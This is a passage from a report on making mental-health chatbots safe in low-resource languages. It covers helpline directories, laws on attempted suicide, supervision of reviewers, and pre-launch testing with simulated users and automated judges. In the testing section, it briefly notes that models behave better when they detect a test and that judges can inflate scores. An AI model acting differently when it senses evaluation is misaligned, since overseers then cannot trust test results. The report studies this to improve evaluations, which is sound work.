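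Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which has its own chatbot, so someone independent should repeat the scoring. The scale also suits English speakers better than others. Location and language together account for only 4 of the 65 points, so an app could score zero on both and still rank as "excellent".

### What a referral directory has to record

Ash, another of the six apps, sent people to Find a Helpline, a global directory. Once the user chose a country, the directory listed at least three services and showed which were open. This is much better than an American number, but a Khasi speaker can't tell from a list sorted by country which Indian helpline has someone who speaks Khasi.

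It is also difficult to establish which low-income countries have no helpline. Child Helpline International, a network of children's helplines, has more than 150 members in over 130 countries and territories, which probably leaves dozens of countries without a member. Some of those countries may have a hospital line that takes calls from children, and some countries with a member may have no line for adults. If a directory lists nothing for a country, there may be no line, or there may be one that nobody reported. A deployer should treat global directories as a source of leads and phone every number before showing it to users.

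| What to record | Why it matters | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, for each shift | The only Luganda speaker may work mornings | Call in Luganda at different hours |
| Opening hours, including holidays | Many crises happen at night | Call just before closing and late at night |
| Cost | A user may have no credit | Dial from a prepaid phone with a zero balance |
| Phone networks | A free short number may work on one network only | Dial from each main network |
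| Age limits | A children's line may turn away a student of 22 | Ask the manager |
| Problems accepted | Some lines handle only HIV or violence | Ask what happens when a caller is suicidal |
| Who answers, and whether they involve the police | Some emergency numbers go straight to a police station | Ask the manager and a local lawyer |
| Other ways to make contact | Some users can't speak aloud | Send a text message and time the reply |

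Each entry also needs the date of the last successful call and the name of the person who made it. Numbers go out of date even in rich countries. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes research in which ChatGPT gave Americans an outdated number. Monthly checks, with at least one call at night and one at a weekend, would catch most changes. The deployer should agree these checks with the helpline first. Testers should say who they are at once and keep each call under a minute, so they don't keep a counsellor from someone in danger.

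A few test calls give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If five calls in Luganda all succeed, the true rate could still be as low as about half. With 10 successes in 20 calls, it probably lies between 30% and 70%. Combining results across months makes more sense than judging each month separately.

The helpline also has to agree to receive people. If one in ten of the 2,651 users flagged in the earlier example phoned it, it would get about 265 calls a month. Staff on Butabika hospital's earlier telephone service answered only about 36 Luganda calls a month. A successful chatbot could overwhelm a line like that and make it worse for the people who already relied on it. Before launch, the two organisations should agree on how many calls the helpline can take, what happens when it is full, and who pays for the extra counsellors.

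### Where people drop out

A correct number is only one link between an alarm and a conversation. Here is an invented example for 100 users whose crises the detector has correctly identified:

| Stage | People left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the crisis | 100 | |
| The user sees a correct number | 90 | 90% |
| The user calls it | 36 | 40% |
| Someone who speaks the user's language answers | 18 | 50% |

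A developer could truthfully advertise that 90% of users in crisis get the right helpline, although 82 of the 100 users whose crises were detected talk to nobody. With a sensitivity of 65%, 100 detected crises imply about 154 real ones, so the 18 users who do talk to someone are less than 12% of all those in crisis.

The example also shows where effort would help. Each line below changes only one stage, except the last, which changes all three.

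| Improvement | People who reach someone |
|---|---|
| Every user sees a correct number | 20 |
| 60% of users call, instead of 40% | 27 |
| 80% of callers reach a speaker of their language, instead of 50% | 29 |
| All three | 48 |

Fixing the last few wrong numbers is worth doing and is probably the cheapest of the three, but it helps only two more people. A button that dials for free might persuade more users to call, and paying the helpline for a second Luganda speaker would help more of those callers. Staff can also phone users. In the service with 650 users described earlier, clinicians did this and reached 42% of the people who triggered an alert, more than twice the 18% in this example, though many people still didn't answer.

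Most services can measure only part of this. The app can count how often users press the helpline number, but not whether anyone answers. The helpline could count callers who mention the chatbot, and the chatbot could ask the next day, "Did you reach someone?", with buttons for the answer. Those figures will miss people who never come back, including some of those who needed help most.

The first conversation is not always enough. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a study of 1,640 patients in American veterans' hospitals. Over six months, those who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour than patients with usual care, and about twice as likely to attend a mental health appointment. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and veterans' hospitals have clinics to refer people to. But a follow-up call takes few resources, and it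 lets a service check whether the first referral led to care.

### When a referral causes harm

Attempting suicide is a crime in Uganda. If the student has already taken an overdose, sending her to a hospital may save her life but also expose her to the police.

LifeLine International's *Decriminalise Suicide Worldwide* counts 25 countries, home to more than 850 million people, where suicide remains a crime, and 27 more where the law is unclear. In 2023, WHO estimated that suicide was a crime in at least 23 countries. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) says that the usual penalty is one to three years in prison, a fine or both. Singapore, Pakistan, Guyana, Ghana, Malaysia and India have removed the offence since 2020, but a court in Pakistan has since reinstated it.

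| Country | Attempted suicide in law, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ghana | No longer a crime since 2023 |
| India | In practice not punished since a 2017 act, and formally repealed in 2024 |
| Jordan | A crime in public places since 2022, with up to six months in prison and a fine |
| Kenya | The High Court ruled the offence unconstitutional in January 2025, but it is still in the penal code |
| Nigeria | Still a crime, with a repeal bill before the Senate |
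| Pakistan | A crime again since May 2026, with an appeal under way |
| Uganda | Still a crime, though campaigners have asked the courts to strike it down |

The law on attempted suicide can change before a chatbot's script is updated. Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026) reports that Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court restored the offence on 18 May 2026. A service that told users in April that attempted suicide was not a crime would have been wrong by June. Nigeria may repeal its offence. Its Senate sent the repeal bill to two committees after a vote on 13 October 2026, but the old penalties still apply, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria Senate Advances Bill to Decriminalize Attempted Suicide* (2026). Kenya's repeal bill was still at its second reading in June 2026, according to Mzalendo's *The Penal Code (Amendment) Bill, 2024 (National Assembly Bills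 No. 53)*. IASP warns that until the bill passes, police and health workers may keep enforcing the old section despite the ruling.

Many of these countries rarely prosecute anyone, but IASP reports that survivors describe police at their hospital bedsides and being detained while still ill. It also reports that fear of arrest affects whether families call an ambulance or tell a doctor the truth. In Pakistan, psychiatrists campaigning against the law said it forced hospitals to involve the police, according to The News' *Criminalising suicide*.

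Laws against suicide generally punish attempts rather than thoughts. Someone who says she wants to die has usually committed no offence, and staff can refer her to a counsellor without putting her in legal danger. The legal risk begins once she has hurt herself, which is when she most needs a hospital. The service should still send her there, because an untreated overdose is far more dangerous than a rarely used law. It can choose a hospital that treats patients first and calls the police only when required, and ask someone she trusts to go with her. Local lawyers should tell the deployer what it must hand over if the police ask for her messages.

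Contacting a helpline can also put a user at risk at home. If she shares a phone, the helpline's number will appear in the call history, and her brother might answer when a counsellor rings back. Staff should call at the time she chose at sign-up, open with the words she chose then, and never tell anyone else that they are from a suicide service. If someone at home is hurting her, a call to "the family" may involve that person. Before suggesting a call or a visit, the chatbot should ask whether she can talk safely where she is. If she says no, she may prefer to write to staff, or to visit a clinic where she can give another believable reason for going, such as a cough.

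A clinic that the chatbot recommends may have nobody available to see the user. A student who borrows the bus fare, waits all morning and gets sent home has lost money and a day, and may conclude that nobody can help her. The chatbot's directory should list a clinic only if someone there has agreed to accept referrals from the chatbot and regularly reports how many new patients the clinic can take.

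### Where no service exists

In some places, the test calls will show that no helpline answers in the language and that the nearest psychiatrist is a day's travel away. The deployer can then try to create the missing service. An existing helpline may be willing to add a few hours a week in the language if someone pays the counsellor. A hospital might accept calls from the chatbot's staff, even if it can't run a public line. Nurses and lay workers can also take referrals if they have training in suicide risk and a supervisor they can reach by phone.

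If all of this fails, whether to launch depends on what the chatbot invites people to tell it. A chatbot with fixed lessons on sleep and breathing can probably go ahead if it clearly states that nobody reads the messages and gives the address of the nearest emergency department. A generative chatbot that presents itself as a counsellor should not launch, because it would encourage people to disclose that they want to die and then have nobody to refer them to. Child Helpline International's 2026 guidelines go further and call AI chatbots unsuitable for any emergency or crisis, including when a user feels suicidal.

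General-purpose assistants are already in use in these places, so developers can't avoid the problem by delaying a launch. When an assistant has no checked number for the user's country and language, it should say so instead of giving an American one. It can still ask whether the user is safe, help them think of someone who could come over, and tell them to go to a hospital if they have hurt themselves. Developers could also pay helplines to add languages, which would help people who never use a chatbot too.

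If a referral pathway had to include a national helpline, this rule could keep places without one waiting for years. But a small pathway can be enough for a small service. With 1,000 users a month, 0.5% of them in crisis, the weaker detector described earlier would raise about 53 alarms, three of them real. One trained nurse could read them in about nine hours, at ten minutes each. Calls to people in danger would take longer, and the nurse can't be awake all night. The deployer could therefore open the chat only while the nurse or a colleague is on call, and admit more users as more people become available to answer.

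## Supervising the service

The nurse who reviews a small service's alarms will sometimes misjudge one, and the chatbot will mishandle some conversations that trigger no alarm. Programmes that rely on lay workers have long had to catch similar mistakes, and a chatbot service can use many of their methods.

### How programmes supervise lay workers

Initial training is usually short. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* (Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies from East Africa and found courses lasting from eight hours to several weeks. A written test can show that a trainee knows she should ask about suicide, but not that she can do it while someone is crying in front of her. WHO and UNICEF therefore developed EQUIP (Ensuring Quality in Psychosocial and Mental Health Care), a free online platform for assessing what trainees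 actually do. *Competency-based Training and Supervision* (Kohrt, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainers in 36 countries used EQUIP for about 10,000 assessments in its first two years.

EQUIP's basic tool is a rating scale called ENACT. An actor plays a client for about ten minutes, and a rater scores the trainee on 15 skills, such as empathy, confidentiality and assessing the risk of self-harm. *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* (Elnasseh, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) explains the four levels. Level 1 means the trainee did something unhelpful or harmful, however well the rest went. Level 2 means the trainee did no harm but missed some of the basic skills. Level 3 requires all the basic skills, and level 4 also requires at least one advanced skill.

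*A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package* (Pedersen, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) reports ENACT scores for 150 health workers and students in Nepal, Peru and Uganda before and after about 20 hours of training. Before the course, 94% scored at level 1 for assessing the risk of harm. Afterwards, 30% still did, and only 6% had reached level 3 or 4. The course made trainees much less likely to do harm, but most still needed someone to check their work and someone to phone when a client mentioned suicide.

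Some programmes require the role play before workers can start. In a Lebanese trial, *Feasibility randomised controlled trial of the Early Adolescent Skills for Emotions*, helpers had nine days of training and a supervised practice round, then had to pass an assessment before they could see distressed teenagers. The results can also guide later supervision by showing what each worker finds hard. One Kenyan trainee told interviewers in a study by Elnasseh and colleagues that she tended to skip the self-harm questions because they felt repetitive.

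Supervisors regularly review workers' cases. In one Ugandan programme in Kasujja and colleagues' review, supervisors used a checklist based on ENACT to observe three or four of each worker's group sessions. In Somaliland, psychologists supervised lay leaders every week by WhatsApp. Workers also need a specialist on call, because a weekly meeting may come too late for a client who plans to attempt suicide that night.

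Kasujja and colleagues found that few studies had properly tested whether supervision keeps quality up. The case for supervision rests mainly on the successful trials that included it, and on results like those of Pedersen and colleagues, which show how much new workers still get wrong.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Role play is easy to adapt from counsellors to chatbots because a tester can play the client. The rule that one harmful act outweighs everything else also suits a chatbot. But a few good role plays are weaker evidence about a chatbot than about a person, because a counsellor who handles three well will probably handle a fourth in much the same way, while a chatbot's reply can change with the spelling or language of the message.

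Case review is easier in one respect, because the service has a complete record of every conversation, while a lay worker's supervisor often depends on what the worker remembers. However, a lay worker can say which client she is worried about, whereas the chatbot passes on only what its detector flags, so reviewers have to search the records for anything it missed.

If a supervisor tells a lay worker that she lectured a client, the worker can do better the next day. To correct a chatbot, however, someone has to change its instructions, its fixed text or its detector, then check that the change worked and broke nothing else. The change then reaches every user at once, along with any new mistake it introduces.

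The service still needs a specialist on call, but the reviewers who read the alarms are now the ones who phone for advice. These reviewers also need the training, role plays and case review that lay workers get.

### Shamiri and its three tiers

Kenya's Shamiri programme supervises lay workers on a large scale. Secondary school students meet in groups once a week for four weeks and learn about gratitude, their own values and the idea that people can change. In randomised trials, the sessions reduced depression and anxiety for at least seven months. *Early Deployment of an Integrated Digital Platform (shamiriOS)*, by Lilan, Osborn and colleagues, reports that by early 2024 the programme had served 76,344 young people with 1,195 lay providers and 111 supervisors, at about $7.48 per student.

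The work is divided into three tiers:

1. Lay providers, mostly aged 18 to 24, lead groups of 6 to 15 students.
2. Clinical supervisors, who have a background in psychology or social work, each oversee about ten lay providers and see individual students who need more help.
3. Psychologists and psychiatrists take the severe or complicated cases.

The lay providers' training is brief. Venturo-Conerly, Roe and colleagues report in *Training and Supervising Lay-providers in Low-income Settings* that 13 of them had ten hours of training for an early trial, mostly role play, compared with an average of 79 hours in other programmes. They met their supervisors twice a week for half an hour, and independent raters who listened to recordings judged the sessions very good to excellent. This level of checking is hard to sustain now that there are more than a thousand lay providers. Supervisors still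 meet them every week, but people review only 10% to 15% of sessions. The Shamiri Institute, which runs the programme, built an automated tool, shamiriAI, to help review the rest.

### An automated supervisor in six schools

Lilan, Mochama and colleagues tested the tool in 2025 with 47 lay providers in six schools near Nairobi (*Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*). At each school session, the coordinator chose three providers by drawing slips of paper and recorded their groups, which produced 52 recordings.

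Students and lay providers mix English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang that draws on both. The researchers further trained a small version of Whisper, an open speech recogniser, on eight hours of earlier Shamiri recordings. They chose it partly because an organisation can run it on its own servers and keep sensitive recordings there, although they trained and tested it on Google Colab, a cloud service. Other software replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the transcript and measurements of pitch, pauses and turn-taking to score the session from 1 to 7 in six areas and write a report for the supervisor. The lay providers learned the results only from their supervisors.

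On an hour of test recordings, the recogniser had a word error rate of 34%. Its character error rate was lower, at 19%, because one wrong ending in a long Swahili word counts as a whole wrong word but only a few wrong letters. The transcripts scored 0.77 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and Lilan and colleagues conclude that they preserve the meaning well enough to judge a session. That is plausible for an hour of talk about gratitude, in which most points come up more than once. It does not show that the transcript of a single voice note is reliable, since one wrong syllable can turn "I want to die" into its opposite. Similarity scores are also poor at detecting this kind of error, because a sentence and its negation share most of their content.

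Two supervisors from other areas also rated each session without seeing the tool's scores.

| Area | Average score, shamiriAI | Average score, people | Sessions where they were within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6% |
| Specifics (the right topic and activities) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 79% |
| Thoroughness | 4.8 | 5.8 | 40% |
| Clarity | 4.5 | 5.9 | 40% |
| Skill | 6.5 | 5.9 | 71% |
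| Purity (nothing from outside the programme) | 6.3 | 6.1 | 73% |

Lilan and colleagues consider the tool's ratings of specifics and purity already good enough to support supervisors' decisions. On one measure of agreement, the tool scored 0.69 to 0.76 for specifics, skill and purity. They describe this as approaching the agreement between the two human raters, though it is higher than the human raters' 0.42 to 0.60.

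Nearly every session was good, which limits what the results can show. For purity, the human averages all lay between 5 and 7, so a rater who gave every session a 6 without listening would always have been within one point. The tool was within one point 73% of the time. The intraclass correlation, which takes into account whether two raters agree on which sessions are better, ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Lilan and colleagues point out that scores this close together would keep the correlation low even for a decent tool. But a supervisor mainly needs to find the few bad sessions, and a sample with hardly any cannot show whether the tool would find them.

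Lilan and colleagues think the tool gave low scores for required contents because it penalised lay providers for leaving out scripted phrases, while human supervisors accepted paraphrases, local idioms and mixed languages. If supervisors passed on such criticism, lay providers might learn to recite the manual in stiff English. A chatbot team that graded replies with the same kind of tool could push its chatbot towards the same stiff language, which puts users off. Newer models probably read Sheng better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a team would have to check this with its own speakers.

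The tool rated the lay providers, not the students' risk, so none of this tests whether AI can spot a crisis. It also can't show whether the tool helps anyone. To find out, the researchers plan a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a small margin set in advance. *shamiriAI*, a project summary by Wellcome, the charity funding the work, lists 1,000 young people and 20 lay providers for the trial. With so few lay providers, two or three unusually good ones in one group could sway the result. Supervisors will stay in charge throughout, so even a clear success would support giving them such a tool, not replacing them with it.

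For now, a chatbot service can reasonably use a second model to sort the queue or suggest conversations for people to read, but it shouldn't let that model close an alarm. A model that is poor at Luganda may misread the same idiom that the detector missed, in which case using both is little better than using one.

### Who reads what

Shamiri's tiers suit a chatbot service fairly well. Trained reviewers do most of the reading, a mental health professional supervises them, and a clinician is on call.

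| What people review | Who reads it first | Who checks the decision | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm, and every message the software couldn't process | The reviewer on duty | The supervisor rereads urgent cases and one in twenty closed alarms | Within the service's time limits for that level of risk |
| A sample of conversations without an alarm | A reviewer who is not handling alarms at that moment | The supervisor reads every suspected crisis | The next day |
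| Every complaint | The supervisor, or someone else who had no part in the case | The clinician, if the user may have come to harm | Within two working days |

The supervisor needs to reread closed alarms because reviewers, like the detector, can miss a crisis. The sample of messages the detector didn't flag has to be recent, because a person whose message it missed may still be in danger and someone should contact her. Users should be able to complain by voice note or with a button, in their own language, since people who found the chatbot hard to write to are unlikely to write to it again.

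The sample is the hardest part to get right because missed crises are rare. In the earlier example of 50,000 users and a weak detector, 47,349 users trigger no alarm and 87 of them are in crisis, or about one in 540. If staff read 500 of these conversations at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding no crisis. Even if they find none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than 280 missed crises a month. After six months of samples with no crises, the upper limit on the rate falls to about 0.1%, or 47 a month.

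Reading another 500 conversations where mistakes are likely also helps, such as those that scored just below the threshold, contained an idiom from the team's list or broke off suddenly. If 2,000 such conversations contained half of the missed crises, reading 500 of them would turn up about 11 missed crises, enough to show the team what its detector gets wrong. The service should still read the random 500 and report those results separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how many crises the service misses overall.

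Reviewers have to understand the language as users write it. If they read a fluent English translation, they can't tell what the translator left out. They should listen to voice notes as well as read the transcripts, because a third of the transcribed words may be wrong and a flat or tearful tone may convey something the words don't. Even native speakers may not understand every user. A 55-year-old Luganda speaker, for example, may not follow a student's slang, so the service should ask applicants to explain a set of real or realistic messages.

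Reviewers will sometimes disagree. Shamiri's human raters agreed only moderately with each other, despite months of training. Two reviewers should therefore read some of the same conversations each week and discuss the ones they judged differently. If the only available speakers have no clinical background, they can follow a protocol and phone a clinician for advice, as lay workers do. A clinician can more easily advise a Khasi speaker on suicide risk than learn Khasi.

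### Hours and staff

A reviewer might need 15 minutes to read the conversation that triggered an alarm, decide what to do and write a note. A real crisis might take her another 45 minutes with the user or with the people who will help. The table applies these times to the earlier example of 50,000 users, with the strong English detector and with the weak detector in a low-resource language. It also includes an assumed 100 complaints a month, at half an hour each.

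| Work in a month | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alarms (1,225 and 2,651) | 306 hours | 663 hours |
| Staying with people in crisis (230 and 163) | 173 hours | 122 hours |
| Reading 1,000 conversations without an alarm, at 3 minutes each | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Handling complaints | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Total | 579 hours | 885 hours |
| Full-time reviewers, at 120 hours each | 5 | 7 to 8 |

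The 120 hours are a full-time month minus leave, breaks, training and supervision. The weaker detector requires about 50% more staff, although it finds fewer people in crisis.

Night cover raises these numbers. A month has about 730 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes six people. That is enough for the English service, whose reviewers can do the sampling and handle complaints in quiet hours. In the low-resource language, alarms and crises alone take 785 hours a month, more than one reviewer on duty can provide. Keeping two on duty at all times would take 12 people. If most alarms come in the evening, the service could employ fewer and have only one on duty in the early morning.

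Recruiting reviewers may be harder than paying them. Shamiri pays its lay providers about $12 for each one-hour session. At that rate, two reviewers on duty around the clock would cost about $17,500 a month, or 35 cents per user, excluding supervisors and clinicians. But it may be very hard to find 12 people who speak Khasi, can judge suicide risk and will work nights. Speakers who have moved abroad could cover the night shifts, since two in the morning in Kampala is early evening in Toronto, but the service would have to send users' messages to another country and pay Canadian wages.

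Better design can also save staff time. In the earlier example, combining a lower threshold with a direct question about suicide left 339 people who answered yes, and handling their alarms would take 85 hours. Reviewers could skim the other 5,831 conversations in two minutes each, which adds 194 hours. The total of 279 hours is less than half of the 663, and the reviewers could still find some of the 40 people in crisis who had answered no. If a service still can't staff its alarms, it should limit its users or hours rather than raise the threshold to match its staffing, because a higher threshold would just hide the people the service fails to reach.

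### The reviewers' own distress

With 12 reviewers, each would handle about 14 real crises and more than 200 false alarms a month. The crises can be upsetting, particularly when a reviewer never learns what happened to the person. Because 15 out of 16 alarms are false, reviewers can also easily start skimming alarms, including the real ones.

Kasujja and colleagues found that studies of lay workers rarely looked at how to prevent burnout, so there is little evidence to guide services. Some sensible precautions cost nothing. Reviewers can alternate between alarms and quieter work during a shift, hand over a case that resembles a loss of their own, and be told how a user is doing if the service knows. Shamiri's weekly supervision covers self-care as well as technique. After a user's death, the supervisor should talk to everyone who dealt with that user, and the service should pay for outside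 counselling.

### Users' privacy

Reading conversations that raised no alarm is harder to justify to users than reading those that did, because most of the people in them are in no danger and may have written about an affair or an abortion. The service should tell users at sign-up that staff read a small sample of these conversations, and why. It can let users opt out of the sample while staff still read any of their conversations that raise an alarm. If many users opt out, the sample will no longer represent everyone, so the service should report how many did.

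Reviewers should see only pseudonyms, and the service should record who opens each conversation, as proposed for STARS. Software can remove names from the sampled conversations, but Lilan and colleagues did not measure how well their software did so, and they suspect it missed more places and organisations in Sheng and Swahili. In a small language community, a reviewer may recognise a neighbour from the story alone. She should then stop reading and pass the conversation to a colleague, which is another reason to have more than one reviewer.

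### The requirement

A deployer should have trained people who understand the users' language read every alarm, every complaint, and a sample of the conversations that raised no alarm. A mental health professional should supervise these reviewers, who should be able to reach a clinician whenever the chat is open. Before their first shift, reviewers should pass a role play on assessing suicide risk without showing any harmful behaviour. The deployer should limit the number of users so that staff can read every alarm in time, including at night.

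An assessor should compare the rota with the times when alarms arrived, and ask how long users waited at the worst hour of the week rather than on average. The assessor should also see the results of the random sample in each language, the reviewers' language tests, and a few cases where a reviewer's finding led to a change in the chatbot.

Developers of general-purpose assistants can't meet the same standard. If a million ChatGPT users a week write about suicide, reading one alarm for each, at 15 minutes per alarm, would take 250,000 hours a week. Developers can still employ reviewers for every language they advertise, give them a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in that language, and publish the reviewers' findings. The sample should be as large for Twi as for English, because a sample proportional to use would contain hardly any Twi.

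## Testing in the local language before launch

Reviewers see a chatbot's mistakes only after a user has read them. Testers can find many of the same mistakes before launch by holding invented conversations with the chatbot, as long as these sound like what people in Kampala or the Khasi hills would write. The work takes six steps:

1. Native speakers and clinicians write the scenarios.
2. Testers hold whole conversations with the complete service, set up as users will get it.
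3. They repeat each conversation several times.
4. People who speak the language score the results, or at least a sample of them.
5. The team runs matching scenarios in English and compares the two.
6. A small group of real users tries the service while clinicians read everything.

### Writing the scenarios

A scenario sets out who an invented user is, what has happened to her, how much danger she is in and how she would describe it. Native speakers write her words. Clinicians set the level of risk and list what a safe service must do, such as asking directly about suicide. They should write the list before anyone sees the chatbot's replies, because a warm tone makes it easy to excuse a reply that doesn't address the user's problem.

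Translating an English test can change what it measures, although it would be quicker than writing a new one. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe an English prompt that asked a model to forge handwriting. The Malay translation used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound innocent. Translation could likewise hide the risk in a message about suicide.

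The writers can start from the team's list of idioms and add mixed-language messages, voice notes and the spellings people use. They also need harmless messages that look dangerous, like the Cantonese "oh no" that contains the word for dying. The scenarios shouldn't read like exam questions, since Garg and colleagues found that models behave better when they detect a test. Someone outside the development team should keep part of the set secret until the final test. Otherwise the developers may fix the chatbot's responses to those particular sentences without improving how it handles the rest of the language.

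### How many scenarios

A crisis counts as missed if the service neither alerts a person nor asks the user directly about suicide. A service that misses 10% of crises would still have about a 4% chance of completing a test of 30 crisis scenarios without a miss. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for such results: if nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The table extends the calculation to tests with one or two misses.

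| Independent crisis scenarios | Highest plausible miss rate: no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A service that misses one crisis in 300 therefore has a better result than a service that misses none in 100.

The calculation works only if the scenarios are independent. A team might write 30 scenarios, make ten versions of each by changing the user's name, age and spelling, and report 300 tests. But if the model knows that "putting down a load" can refer to suicide, it will probably pass all ten versions of that scenario, and if it doesn't, it will probably fail them all. The extra nine versions reveal little about whether it knows any other idiom. A standard formula gives the number of independent tests that such a set is worth:

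effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of conversations, *m* is the number of versions per scenario, and *r* is how strongly the versions succeed or fail together, from 0 to 1. With 300 conversations and ten versions per scenario, an *r* of 0.5 makes the conversations equivalent to about 55 independent tests. If the service misses none, its true miss rate could still be about 5.5%. With an *r* of 1, the 300 conversations are equivalent to only 30 independent tests.

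This mistake is common in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a test of 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the link between versions of the same question almost doubled the margin of error. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the link between those questions tripled it. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit, and a chatbot team can do the same with its scenarios.

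Versions of the same scenario are still useful for showing whether a spelling or dialect makes the detector fail, but they don't replace new scenarios. Stories by the same writer may also share that writer's habits, so ten stories each from 30 writers of different ages and from different towns would be a better source than a hundred each from three writers.

### Whole conversations with a simulated user

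Testers should use the same app as users, on a cheap phone with a slow connection, and leave the detector, the fixed messages and the staff alerts switched on. A test of the language model alone could miss a crisis message that never loads or an alert that goes to a phone nobody carries.

Test conversations also have to be long enough for the danger to change. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes a scenario in which a 35-year-old woman insists that she is fine, just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given her cat away and has cancelled her therapy because there is no point. A chatbot that accepts her denial may respond well for several messages and still fail to help her.

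EMPATH automates such conversations in four stages:

1. The software picks one of 140 instructions, which describe a situation and its hidden risk, and one of 34 personas, which describe a user's age, family, money and way of writing.
2. A language model called the auditor plays this user. It makes up each message in response to the chatbot, and can go back to an earlier point to try something different.
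3. Another model, the judge, reads the whole conversation. It scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 19 metrics, including crisis detection, referral, excessive agreement and cultural sensitivity, and has to quote the passages that justify each score.
4. To check whether the judge is too generous, the same model scores the conversation again under a stricter rubric, which replaces each general score with five pass-or-fail questions. For crisis detection, these include whether the chatbot asked at least one question about safety.

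Chacón Sartori tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 19 conversations each. The average score was 8.49 under the ordinary rubric and 7.14 under the strict one. On ten of the 19 metrics the average fell by at least a point, and on five it rose. These are some of the changes:

| Metric | Ordinary rubric | Strict rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessing risk as the conversation goes on | 8.7 | 5.3 |
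| Clinically appropriate replies | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Not bringing up past trauma uninvited | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Remembering what the user said | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The strict rubric also changed the top-scoring model from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. Chacón Sartori calls the higher scores inflated, and many of them probably are, because a general impression of kindness can lead a scorer to overlook a missing safety question. But each figure in the table averages only three conversations, and no clinician scored the metrics, so the study cannot establish which rubric is more accurate. The strict rubric's practical advantage is that a native speaker can check its answers one by one.

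EMPATH was built for Mexican Spanish and US English, and all the reported conversations were in Mexican Spanish. A team in Uganda could adapt the method, but the results don't show how chatbots behave in Luganda. Adapting it may not be easy, because the auditor model has to write like a distressed Luganda speaker. A model that handles the language badly will write textbook sentences, so a person should play the user in such languages.

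### Repeating each run

Chacón Sartori ran every conversation five times. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three models overall, but its score for giving crisis resources still ranged from 2 to 10 across runs with the same instruction and persona. A single run could also understate a model's performance. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in the original test but averaged 9.4 over the five repeats.

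Chacón Sartori attributes this variation to the chatbot, but some of it may come from the auditor, which also wrote different messages each time and may have made the danger clearer in some runs than in others. Testers can separate the two sources by having a Luganda speaker play the user once, then using software to send the same messages in four new conversations. A reader discards any repeat in which the user's answers no longer fit the chatbot's questions, and any variation that remains comes from the chatbot.

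If a service mishandles a scenario one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing it, five runs have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. After a few repeats, though, testing new scenarios is a better use of time. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question four times halves the variance of the result (the square of its random error), but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of the variance. For safety, the team should count a scenario as missed if the service misses it in any run, because an average would hide a failure that affects one user in five.

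### How well an automated judge agrees with clinicians

EMPATH's scores held up fairly well when a judge from another company repeated the scoring, with 93% within one point of the originals. Most scores were between 8 and 10, however, so close agreement was easy to reach. The comparison with people is much weaker. Two psychologists read pairs of conversations and chose the better one in each pair. The judge agreed with one psychologist 76% of the time and with the other 60%, but the psychologists agreed with each other only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Each figure is based on at most 21 comparisons.

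*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the VERA-MH test, which covers only suicide risk. A model plays 100 invented users, twice each, in conversations of up to 30 turns. A judge then answers up to 35 questions, nearly all of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. Any serious fault determines the rating for that area, so developers can see which question the chatbot failed. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

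Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the test with only ten invented users. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.77 and the main judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81, which is good. But even in English, the automated judges missed between 15% and 23% of the 106 ratings that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its habits.

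The simulated users performed worse than the judge. The team had instructed them to disclose their suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree, but clinicians' impressions of how much they disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Indirect disclosure is the hardest kind to detect, so a test that cannot reliably produce it may be too easy.

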